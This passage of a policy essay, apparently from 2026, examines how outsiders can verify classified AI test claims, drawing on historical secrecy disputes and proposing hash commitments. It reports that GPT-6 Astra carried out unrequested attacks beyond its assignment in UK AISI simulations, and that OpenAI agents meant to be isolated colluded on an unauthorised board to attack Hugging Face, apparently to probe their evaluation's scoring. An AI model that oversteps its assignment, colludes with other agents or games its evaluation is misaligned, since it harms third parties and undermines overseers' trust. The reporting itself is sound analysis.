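A completed review also isn't official approval. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited the review around Astra's launch, when he also said the model qualified as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that the review expressly carries no power to approve models before release. Buyers therefore can't infer from it that an agency certified the model as safe or agreed with Brockman about AGI.

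#### What OpenAI and UK AISI published

OpenAI has released a good deal of information about Astra itself. It said Astra was its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous abilities. A model crosses the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out a complete attack on such a target given only a general goal.

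The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan summarised the evidence in *ألتمان*. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and used them to get past the defences. OpenAI also said Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. Al Bayan added that the company's safety claims are hard to assess without independent confirmation.

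The refusal figure sounds reassuring, and it is a real improvement if the two tests were comparable. But a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can suspend an account that keeps trying, so the actual risk could be much lower. It could also be higher if attackers use methods that OpenAI's test left out. OpenAI did publish a number that people can argue about, while Altman gave none when he said "productive."

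UK AISI provided a partial outside check at the end of September. It had tested an early version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off. The model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

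This worrying finding concerns the model's behaviour as well as its skill. Customers use Astra with the filters on, so the results don't show how often it would do this for them. But they show that a government institute can report a serious problem with an American frontier model, including a percentage and a comparison. It would be useful to know whether the American testers saw the same behaviour and what OpenAI told them about it. UK AISI's findings appeared more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, too late to inform the first customers.

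Nobody has given a reason to doubt that the review took place, and inventing one would have been a foolish risk for OpenAI, because officials could have denied it. The claim that Astra has powerful cyber abilities is partly supported. OpenAI published its grounds for the claim, and UK AISI's simulation is consistent with them, but the strongest examples come from OpenAI itself. Whether the review was productive is unresolved.

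#### Altman's prediction about the next models

Altman also made urgent claims about models that outsiders could not test. He told Axios that much more capable models were coming soon and asked people to prepare, saying "Take our word for it." He expected the next generation to be "sobering for everybody" (Axios, 2026).

A prediction like this is easier to check if the company releases the model. But later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Giving up a release costs money, so the concerns are more likely to have been real. The decision doesn't show how capable the model was, since a company may hold back a model that is hard to control even if it isn't a great advance. So it is better evidence that Altman takes safety seriously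 than that his prediction about capabilities is correct.

### How outsiders could check the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI faced a much harder test of its credibility after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Warner's claim also concerns models getting into computer systems during an evaluation, but the public learned far more about the Hugging Face attack.

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents (models that work through many steps autonomously) had probably carried it out. Because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, OpenAI could no longer decide whether the public would hear of it. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own reports.

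METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. These claims are specific, and OpenAI or Redwood could have disputed them. Hugging Face could have too, because it could compare the reports with the records on its own computers.

The public evidence therefore supports the claim that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's admission also went against its interests, since it was preparing to release Astra. An outsider who distrusts the company can compare its account with the other two reports, which is impossible with the review of Astra or the tests of Mythos on government systems.

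METR and Redwood presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to read what the agents had written, so they could have missed anything OpenAI didn't give them. The three reports are also based on the same logs, so they are less independent than three separate investigations would be. These limits matter more for details of what happened inside OpenAI's systems than for the broad facts, which the victim could confirm.

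It is especially hard to say why the agents did it. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers. That may be the best reading of the messages, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its behaviour. The evidence therefore only partly supports METR's explanation, though it supports METR's count of the agents much more strongly.

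## Earlier cases in which the secret evidence was later opened

Outsiders may not be able to read the NSA's tests of Mythos for decades, but they can already read much of the once-secret evidence behind three older disputes, about Soviet missiles, a government cipher and Iraqi weapons. In a fourth case, the American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, most of the evidence is still classified, but the invasion confirmed the main claim.

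### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American politicians and columnists warned of a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. Senator John F. Kennedy repeated the warning in his 1960 presidential campaign, saying that October that the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war", as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts.

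The warnings drew on National Intelligence Estimates, classified documents in which the intelligence agencies give their joint judgment and record their disagreements. In late 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan argues that nobody had solid evidence for this number.

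Air Force analysts had earlier predicted 500 Soviet long-range bombers. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This suggested that the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. Kaplan writes that after the bomber forecast failed, the Air Force essentially kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

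The agencies' figures for mid-1961 fell as the date approached:

| Date of estimate | Majority or CIA figure for Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | Low end of the majority's range |
| August 1960 | Between the other two | About 200 | About 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 (at the time of writing) | About 50 | Agreed with the majority |
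| Later CIA count | 4 | | |

Only the Army and Navy's estimate of "a few" came close. Other analysts had distrusted their low figures because both services competed with the Air Force for money and would gain if the Soviet missile force looked small. The Air Force had the opposite incentive. People who knew about these motives had good reason to distrust all three services, but couldn't tell from them which estimate was right.

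#### Who saw which numbers

Few people outside the agencies knew how much the analysts disagreed. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the estimates to contractors, including RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. RAND's analysts kept receiving the Air Force's figures and mostly didn't know that other agencies had lower ones. They thought they were being cautious when they calculated the effects of an attack with only 150 or 250 missiles, but some agencies were predicting 50.

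Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri, a former Secretary of the Air Force, had his own source in Thomas Lanphier, a former assistant who worked for Convair. Convair built America's Atlas ICBM and was likely to win more orders if the Soviet programme was large. In August 1958 Symington took Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence. Lanphier said that the Soviets had tested many more ICBMs than the six the CIA had counted. A committee looked for the extra tests and found none.

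Lanphier was right that six tests didn't fit a forecast of 100 Soviet ICBMs within a year or two, since in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. He concluded that the CIA had missed some tests, but it was the forecast that was wrong. Symington, in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, told the President that Dulles seemed to have "heavily underrated" Soviet progress.

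Dulles defended the newer, lower figures in a Top Secret hearing on 29 January 1960, before two Senate panels chaired by Lyndon Johnson. The administration had recently begun estimating how many missiles the Soviets would probably build, instead of how many they could build. Senators suspected it of changing the method to make the gap disappear. Dulles repeatedly answered that the agencies also had better evidence, but the senators remained sceptical. Although they could question him freely in secret, they still reached the wrong conclusion, partly because they trusted the Air Force's figures more than his.

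#### Why Eisenhower did not rebut the claim

President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed. In 1958 he had asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out why the Soviets had fewer bombers than forecast. Goodpaster learned that the forecast had relied on false assumptions, including a second factory that the Soviets never built.

Eisenhower's best evidence about missiles came from the U-2, a spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. He could not publish the photographs without admitting that American pilots were violating Soviet airspace. The Soviet government already knew this, because it had tracked the planes and complained privately, so the secrecy mainly kept the American public from learning about the flights. But a public admission could have forced the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to respond, and Eisenhower was hoping for an arms control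 agreement.

The photographs also couldn't yet prove that there was no missile gap. The U-2 had not covered most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles, so Air Force generals could always say that the missiles were somewhere else. In early 1960, Eisenhower's own agencies were still forecasting well over 100 Soviet launchers. At most, he could have shown that the evidence for a gap was thin.

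Kennedy learned some of this before the election. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day cites a letter in which Dulles described briefing Kennedy for just over two hours on 23 July 1960, partly about Soviet missiles. Kennedy asked how the United States compared, and Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Day thinks Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force while the uncertainty lasted, but rejects the story that officials kept him uninformed until he became president.

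#### How the evidence came out

In August 1960 one Corona satellite mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. Over the next year, better pictures showed that many suspected launch sites were something else or were barely started. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

In a secret estimate of September 1961, now published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies announced "a sharp downward revision." They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, while the Air Force still dissented and expected about 250. The actual number was 91, so the agencies forecast much better once they had good photographs.

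The exaggeration concerned the Soviet missiles that could reach America. In the estimate, the agencies still thought that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, leaked the main finding in the Washington Post. By then Kennedy was president and had asked Congress for more missiles. He later joked about his part in spreading the myth, in a recording played at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Johnson told an audience in 1967, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

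### The Data Encryption Standard

In the 1970s, outsiders suspected the NSA of hiding a weakness in a cipher it had helped test. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) wanted a cipher to protect unclassified government data. It chose an IBM design and asked the NSA to evaluate it. The government adopted the result in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

DES scrambles a message with a secret key of 56 binary digits, or bits. Anyone who intercepts the message can try all 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Part of the scrambling uses tables called S-boxes, which replace small groups of bits with others. If a designer chooses these tables badly, an attacker may find a shortcut that avoids trying all the keys.

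Officials said publicly that the cipher was sound. Critics, notably Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, thought the key was too short. Some also feared that the NSA had put a "trapdoor" in the S-boxes so that it could read other people's messages. IBM would not publish all its design criteria, saying that the NSA's tests had revealed something sensitive and that the agency had asked it not to discuss this.

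Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began to investigate in late 1977. They interviewed scientists inside and outside government, read more than 200 pages of documents and wrote a classified study. The committee's public version, *Unclassified Summary* (1978), is four pages long. The committee concluded that the NSA "did not tamper with the design" and that IBM had made all the relevant decisions. It also disclosed that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes.

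Readers had to take the finding about tampering on trust, because the committee didn't publish the design criteria either. The committee could say more about the key. At a 1976 workshop, most participants thought a machine costing $10 million to $12 million could try every key in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted a $72 million machine could do it in a day by 1990. The committee declined to settle the argument, but reported that the "overwhelming majority" of scientists it consulted considered DES safe for at least five to ten years.

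#### Strong tables and a short key

In 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a new attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. The attack worked well against several other ciphers but surprisingly poorly against DES. Small changes to the S-boxes would have made DES much easier to break.

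Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, explained in 1994 that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. The team kept its design criteria secret at the NSA's request, because publishing them would have shown other people how to attack weaker ciphers. The design suspected of hiding a trapdoor was a defence, and the NSA had a good reason for keeping it secret.

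The critics were right that the DES key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. It could test about 90 billion keys a second, so trying them all would have taken roughly nine days. According to an internal NSA history, later declassified, the agency had wanted to reduce the key from 64 bits to 48, and 56 was a compromise. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same machine would have needed about six and a half years to try every 64-bit key.

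The committee's summary was accurate but incomplete. Nobody outside government is known to have broken DES by trying keys within ten years of its adoption. But the summary left out that the NSA had pushed for an even shorter key. Knowing this would have given readers a reason to ask whether the agency wanted to be able to break the cipher itself. The government also continued to approve DES for some uses until 2005, long after the period most of the scientists had vouched for.

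The committee was right to clear the NSA of tampering, but outsiders had to wait more than a decade to find that out. A legislature can examine secret technical evidence and reach a sound conclusion, at least when its staff can interview independent scientists as well as the agency.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In autumn 2002 Congress was deciding whether to authorise President George W. Bush to use force against Iraq. His administration said Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, which US intelligence agencies wrote in about three weeks.

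Congress received the classified estimate, of about 90 pages, at the beginning of October. On 4 October the CIA published a white paper of about 25 pages on the same subject. People can now compare the two, because the government has declassified most of the estimate:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Many conclusions began with "we judge" or "we assess" | The CIA removed many of these phrases, so judgments read as facts |
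| Nuclear programme | The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive effort under way to get nuclear weapons | All intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons |
| Aluminium tubes | The State and Energy departments doubted that Iraq wanted them for enriching uranium | "Some" specialists thought that the tubes were probably for conventional weapons |
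| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building them mainly to spread chemical or biological agents | No mention of the Air Force's doubts |

The changes to the third item show how a summary can mention dissent but leave out why it matters. The Energy Department employed the government's leading experts on uranium centrifuges. A reader who knew they were among the doubters would have taken the objection much more seriously than one who read only that "some" specialists disagreed.

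The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the white paper in a 2004 report. It noted that the CIA had also added a suggestion that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland, which made the threat seem greater than the classified text supported.

#### How many senators read it

Every senator could read the full estimate in a secure room. In 2004, The Washington Post, citing congressional aides who guarded the document, reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond its five-page summary. That number may be too low, because other senators later said they had read the full estimate. Some senators relied on briefings or cleared staff. Nobody has published a complete record of who read it.

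Bob Graham, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, read the classified 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and noticed that the public version left out important doubts. He pressed the CIA to release more. On 7 October its director, George Tenet, sent him a letter declassifying a few passages. They included the judgments that Iraq seemed unlikely for the time being to attack the United States with chemical or biological weapons, and that this could change if Saddam thought an American attack was inevitable. The House authorised force by 296 votes to 133 on 10 October, and the Senate did so by 77 to 23 early the next day, with Graham voting against.

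After the March 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The Senate committee found that most of the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

The classified version was therefore wrong too. A senator who read all of it would have found good reasons to doubt the nuclear claims, but the State Department's analysts broadly shared the majority's belief in the chemical and biological weapons. She also wouldn't have learned how weak some of the sources were. Much of the evidence about mobile biological laboratories came from an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball. German intelligence handled him, and CIA officers had not been able to question him. To find out, she would have needed to see the reports behind the estimate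 and ask who had met the source.

### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In November 2021 American officials began warning allied governments and members of Congress that Russia might be preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. Memories of Iraq made the warning harder to believe. In early December the administration gave reporters an unclassified document with satellite photographs and an estimate that Russia was planning to use up to 175,000 troops. Over the next two months officials accused Russia of preparing a staged attack as a pretext for invading. On 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade.

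Officials released conclusions but very little of the evidence for them. On 3 February Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked the State Department to support its claim that Russia was planning a fake video of a Ukrainian attack. The spokesman, Ned Price, replied that the declassified information was the evidence. Lee said it wasn't, and brought up Iraq's supposed weapons.

Some people with access to secrets also had doubts. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that the warnings were causing panic. France's top military officer later said French analysts had expected Russia not to invade because it would lose too much. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road.

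Members of Congress mostly accepted that the danger was serious but couldn't agree on what to do. Senators negotiated over sanctions without passing a bill. On 17 February, a week before Russia invaded, the Senate approved a nonbinding resolution supporting Ukraine.

The invasion confirmed the main warning, but not everything officials had said. The fake video never appeared, perhaps because the disclosure made it useless or because the report was wrong. American officials also judged Russia's plans much better than they judged how the war would go, since they expected Kyiv to fall quickly and it didn't.

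Outsiders could check part of the warning at the time. Commercial satellites photographed the troops, and people near the border posted videos of military trains. Outsiders could not check Putin's intentions, but the officials' prediction would prove right or wrong within weeks. That put the officials' reputations at risk in a way that a claim about a secret test score does not.

### What carries over to AI tests

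Secrecy concealed how little evidence there was for the missile gap and for Iraq's weapons. It also let a false suspicion about the S-boxes persist for years and made an accurate warning about Ukraine harder to believe. A reader therefore can't assume that a secret claim about AI is exaggerated just because officials won't show the evidence.

Dissent was often left out when secret information reached a larger audience. RAND received the Air Force's figures without the other services' objections, and the CIA's white paper referred to named experts only as "some" specialists. If officials publish a short statement saying that a model is dangerous, the public shouldn't infer that all the testers agreed, because any disagreement may be in a footnote that only people with clearance can read.

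These four cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. They are famous because people argued about them, and correct routine estimates seldom attract a public inquiry. Adding the accident report from the *Reynolds* case would change the tally but would not make the sample representative.

AI tests also differ from these cases because commercial developers build the models, keep their own results and may profit from a frightening reputation. In the missile gap, Khrushchev controlled the missiles and a separate party, Convair, had the commercial interest, but an AI company may have both roles. However, independent researchers can test a model once it goes on sale, whereas private citizens could not fly over Siberia in 1960 to count launchers.

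There is a definite answer to how many missiles a country has, even if it takes years to find. Declassifying an AI test score may instead start a new argument, because the score depends on how the testers ran the test.

AI results also go out of date faster. It took about four years to disprove the missile gap and 17 to explain the S-boxes, whereas a company may replace its model within months. Old records could still be useful if they showed that agencies had used the same faulty benchmark on later models.

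An accurate warning about AI may prevent the event that would have confirmed it. If the NSA finds that a model can break into a network and engineers repair the network in time, no break-in occurs. Years later, outsiders could easily mistake the warning for a false alarm like the missile gap.

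## Which parts need secrecy and how the rest could be checked

If the NSA finds that a model can break into a network, it has good reason to keep that secret until engineers have repaired the network. It has much less reason to hide which law allows it to run the test. The administration has withheld both kinds of information.

### The case for secrecy

If the NSA's report showed that a model got into a military supply system through an outdated login page, a hostile intelligence service that read it would know which system to attack and where to start. Even a vaguer statement could help attackers. If they learned only that a commercial model had entered some unnamed supply system within two hours, they would know it was worth trying the same model on every supply system they could reach. Software makers can often issue a fix within days, but owners of old equipment in a power station or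 on a warship may need months to install it.

Published test tasks also lose their value once they end up in a model's training data, which is why Scale AI held back DualChem's questions. An agency that published its cyber tasks would have to keep writing new ones, and it could no longer compare this year's models with last year's on the same test.

A developer who knew the exact threshold for a covered frontier model could aim just below it. If the threshold were 50 per cent of simulated attacks, a company whose model completed 53 per cent could train it to fail a few more without making it much less dangerous. Companies have little reason to do this while the framework is voluntary, because they can decline the review, but they would have a strong reason if a law let officials block covered models. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises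 the order's secrecy but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and it may want to use a flaw that a model has found before the software's maker fixes it. Agencies already decide whether to tell the maker about flaws that people find or keep them for spying, and in 2017 the White House published the rules for those decisions. The government has since reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Outsiders can therefore read the rules and the number of flaws disclosed that year without learning which flaws the NSA kept.

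A columnist at Semafor defended the administration's secrecy about AI testing. He agreed that it does not inspire confidence, since nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret. But he thought the government had nothing to hide yet, because the private sector knows more about AI safety than it does. He saw the framework's real use as giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which officials would want to keep private anyway.

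If he is right that officials have little to hide, publishing the framework would do little harm. His point about a head start is a good reason to conceal what agencies learn about particular weaknesses, but not to conceal which companies took part. He also compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe through decades of regulation and learning from mistakes. Crash investigators helped by publishing their findings, so airlines could learn from each other's accidents.

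### What each item would give away

The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for some records than for others. The ratings in this table are rough judgments, and a particular document could be an exception.

| Item | Harm from release | Loss from secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | High, because developers could train on them and some may describe real networks | Outsiders can't tell whether the tasks resemble real attacks |
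| Vulnerabilities found | Very high until engineers fix them, then much lower | Owners of similar systems don't know to look for the same flaw |
| Scores | Low for an overall success rate, higher for a breakdown by type of system | Nobody outside can check an urgency claim based on them |
| Threshold | Moderate for an exact number, low for a description in words | Developers can't prepare, and legislators don't know what a designation means |
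| Participating companies | Low, though a name could reveal an unannounced model | Customers don't know which products officials have tested, and favouritism is harder to spot |
| Legal authority | Almost none | Nobody can properly argue that officials have exceeded it |
| Framework text | Low, apart from any passages on how officials protect the models | Smaller developers and most legislators can't read the rules |

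People will probably argue most about the scores. From an overall success rate on a simulated network, a criminal could learn that a model is good at hacking, but he could also learn that by trying it. A foreign government might learn how advanced American models are, but the developers already advertise that. A breakdown by equipment would be more dangerous, because it could show that the model is especially good at attacking one make of water-pump controller. An agency could release the overall rate and withhold the breakdown. UK AISI has published success rates for Mythos and Astra, so at least one government with similar worries considers figures like these safe to release.

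Officials could keep the exact threshold secret but describe it publicly in words. OpenAI already publishes a description of its "Critical" cyber level. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require every large developer to publish the risk thresholds it uses. It would be odd for Congress to require this of companies while the government's own threshold remained entirely classified.

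Officials could protect a developer's launch plans by waiting until its model goes on sale to name it as a participant. They could name the statutes they rely on without waiting. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. The government may be entitled to withhold its lawyers' advice, but it could still state its legal position.

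### The coalition's request for the framework

On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). The letter appears to be the request by the Center for Democracy and Technology that CBS News reported the next day. The signatories range politically from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank.

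The groups accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. They wanted the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", and argued that Congress needs the text while it writes its own rules for frontier models. This is a moderate request, but "standards" could include the classified threshold, so it doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether that threshold should stay secret.

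They also warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories. The letter contains no example of a laboratory that has lost business this way. Many small developers may never face the review, because people familiar with the plans told Politico that it would cover only top-tier American products, according to Semafor.

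Still, a growing company can't tell when its models will become powerful enough to interest officials, or what officials would ask for. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can plan for this because they commented on a draft. A company hoping to be chosen as a trusted partner also doesn't know how officials choose. The White House could remove most of this disadvantage by publishing seven pages, so it should have a fairly good reason if it doesn't.

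### Summaries and release dates

Agencies could publish an unclassified summary of each classified evaluation. Officials already have to mark each portion of a classified document with its own level, so an editor can quickly find the paragraphs that are safe to release. A useful summary could be very short. This one is invented:

The NSA tested one model on 12 systems, giving it an ordinary employee's password and five attempts at each system. The model got into nine systems at least once and succeeded in 21 of the 60 attempts. CISA's analysts thought three of the nine should not count because the testers had turned off the monitoring software.

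The summary would show readers that "it got into most of our systems" and "it failed most of the time" described the same test, without identifying any system or flaw. It would also show that a government agency with relevant expertise had objected, and why.

The official who classified the results, or a superior, would have to approve the release. The developer might also have to approve it if its agreement with the government covered the findings. The President could order agencies to publish summaries, and Congress could require it by law. Either way, an agency could still write a summary that was accurate but misleading. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1978 summary on DES cleared the NSA of tampering but left out that the agency had wanted an even shorter key. Letting dissenting analysts approve the wording of their objections could help prevent this. The CIA would then have needed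 the consent of the Energy Department's centrifuge experts to describe them only as "some" specialists.

Some results are too dangerous to summarise at first, but an agency could set a date for releasing them. An official who classifies a score is already supposed to look for a suitable date or event before using the ten-year default. She could write that the score becomes unclassified when engineers have fixed the flaws, or after one year, whichever comes first. Similarly, the security researchers at Google's Project Zero generally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

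A fixed declassification date can fail because officials may extend it. Tying declassification only to the completion of repairs is weaker still, since the owner of an old system may never finish them. Declassification also doesn't oblige anyone to publish. The NSA could let the classification lapse and still withhold the score under its 1959 Act, so the rule would have to include a duty to release the record. Even a one-year delay would be too long for a legislator who has to vote next month, though she could later use the record to judge how far to trust the agency's next warning.

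### A commitment that outsiders can check later

An agency that delays publication could change its records in the meantime. It can rule this out with a cryptographic commitment, which lets it fix the contents of a file now and reveal them later. The method uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of digits called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used American standard, produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one.

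Suppose an agency finishes ten tests of a model in June 2027, and three of the results are alarming:

1. The agency puts the full list of tests and results in a file, M. It also generates a random value of 256 bits, r.
2. It joins the two and publishes the hash, C = SHA-256(r ‖ M), where the two bars mean that M follows r.
3. An official tells the public about the three alarming results and keeps everything else secret.
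4. In June 2028 the agency publishes r and M. Anyone can compute the hash on a laptop and compare it with C.

If the hashes match, readers know that the agency has not altered the file since June 2027. They can also see the results that the official left out. In the earlier example, where the official reported only the three alarming results out of ten, seeing the other seven should reduce a reader's belief that the model is dangerous from 66 per cent to 16 per cent.

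The random value keeps outsiders from guessing the contents early. If each of the ten tests has only two possible results, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible result sheets. Someone who knew the names of the tests and the layout of the file could hash all 1,024 sheets and see which one matched. With the random value included, she would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values for each sheet, which is infeasible.

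To alter the record undetected, the agency would need two different files with the same hash. The fastest known general method takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for a hash of this length. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly ten trillion years.

The calculation assumes that nobody finds a weakness in SHA-256. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December the NSA urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether those disclosures affect hash functions. A cautious agency could publish a second hash from a function with a different design, so that a forger would have to defeat both.

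An agency misusing the method is a much greater risk than weak cryptography. The agency could leave an inconvenient test out of the file before hashing it, which is easier to catch if it commits to the list of tests and the scoring rules before testing starts. It could also publish hashes of several different files and later reveal only the file that suits it, or refuse to reveal any. To address this, it could number the hashes and give a copy of each file to an outside body such as GAO.

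The agency could also publish a separate hash for each test, each made with its own random value. Outsiders would then know how many tests there were, which they have never known for the classified benchmarking process. If the agency later released seven of the ten tests, outsiders would know that three were still secret.

No new law is necessary, but a security official would have to agree that a hash of a classified file is safe to publish. Publishing the hash also wouldn't show whether the tests were good. If the scoring rule counted a failed login as a break-in, the record would still contain that mistake when it was opened.

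### Letting other people read the full results

A panel of independent scientists with clearances could read the whole test report, which is necessary to find a mistake like that. JASON, a group of academic scientists that has advised the government since 1960, is a good precedent. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' work on how plutonium ages inside nuclear warheads. Officials had estimated that the plutonium parts would last at least 45 to 60 years, which strengthened the case for building replacements soon. JASON found that most types should last at least 100 years, and the government published its conclusions. The finding was one reason Congress declined 2008 funding for a planned replacement warhead.

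A similar panel could examine the cyber benchmark if the NSA gave its members access and the developers let them see confidential material. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But a panel would only have to check the government's work, and the government can grant clearances to the people it needs.

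Panels can fail in less obvious ways, such as when the agency chooses the members, frames a narrow question or edits the published conclusions. Many of the best-qualified people have worked for a frontier developer or hope to. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. A panel would have this difficulty even with complete access.

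An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a government agency, can usually start an inquiry without a request. The NSA's inspector general could check what the agency's director told senators against the test report. But few auditors know much about machine learning, and the inspector general's own report might be classified. The Defense Secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing certain national security matters, though he has to tell Congress why. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

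GAO works for Congress, so the White House has less control over it. Hickok rightly objects that the June order gives GAO no role and requires no unclassified summary for Congress. But GAO can audit agencies without a role in the order, because its power to do so comes from statute, and a committee chair can ask it to examine the benchmark. Agencies have long resisted its requests for intelligence records, though, and it can't sue for records about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence.

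Even if committee chairs hired machine-learning specialists with security clearances, agencies would still decide what to show them. A specialist could tell a senator that a benchmark's tasks were too easy, but the senator could not share that with voters.

If nobody asks the right question, an employee may have to raise the problem. Under a 1998 law, someone working for an intelligence agency can report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send a credible complaint to the intelligence committees. An urgent concern can include a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity, so the law could cover an analyst who thinks senators have heard an exaggerated account of a test. But in 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence delivered a complaint about Trump's dealings with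 Ukraine more than three weeks late. The law also doesn't protect anyone who gives classified information to a newspaper.

These last two remedies depend on whether the benchmark counts as an intelligence activity. If it does, the whistleblower law applies, but the President can more easily block a lawsuit by GAO. If it counts as ordinary network defence, a GAO lawsuit is harder to block, but the analyst has less whistleblower protection. Congress could settle this by writing both protections into a law on AI testing.

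Employees of AI companies need separate protection. Representative Jay Obernolte has a bill on AI whistleblowers, and a bipartisan package he introduced in April with Representative Ted Lieu includes support for them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Such employees could reveal that their company had hidden an alarming result, but they could not lawfully publish one from the NSA.

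### Evidence from outside the classified process

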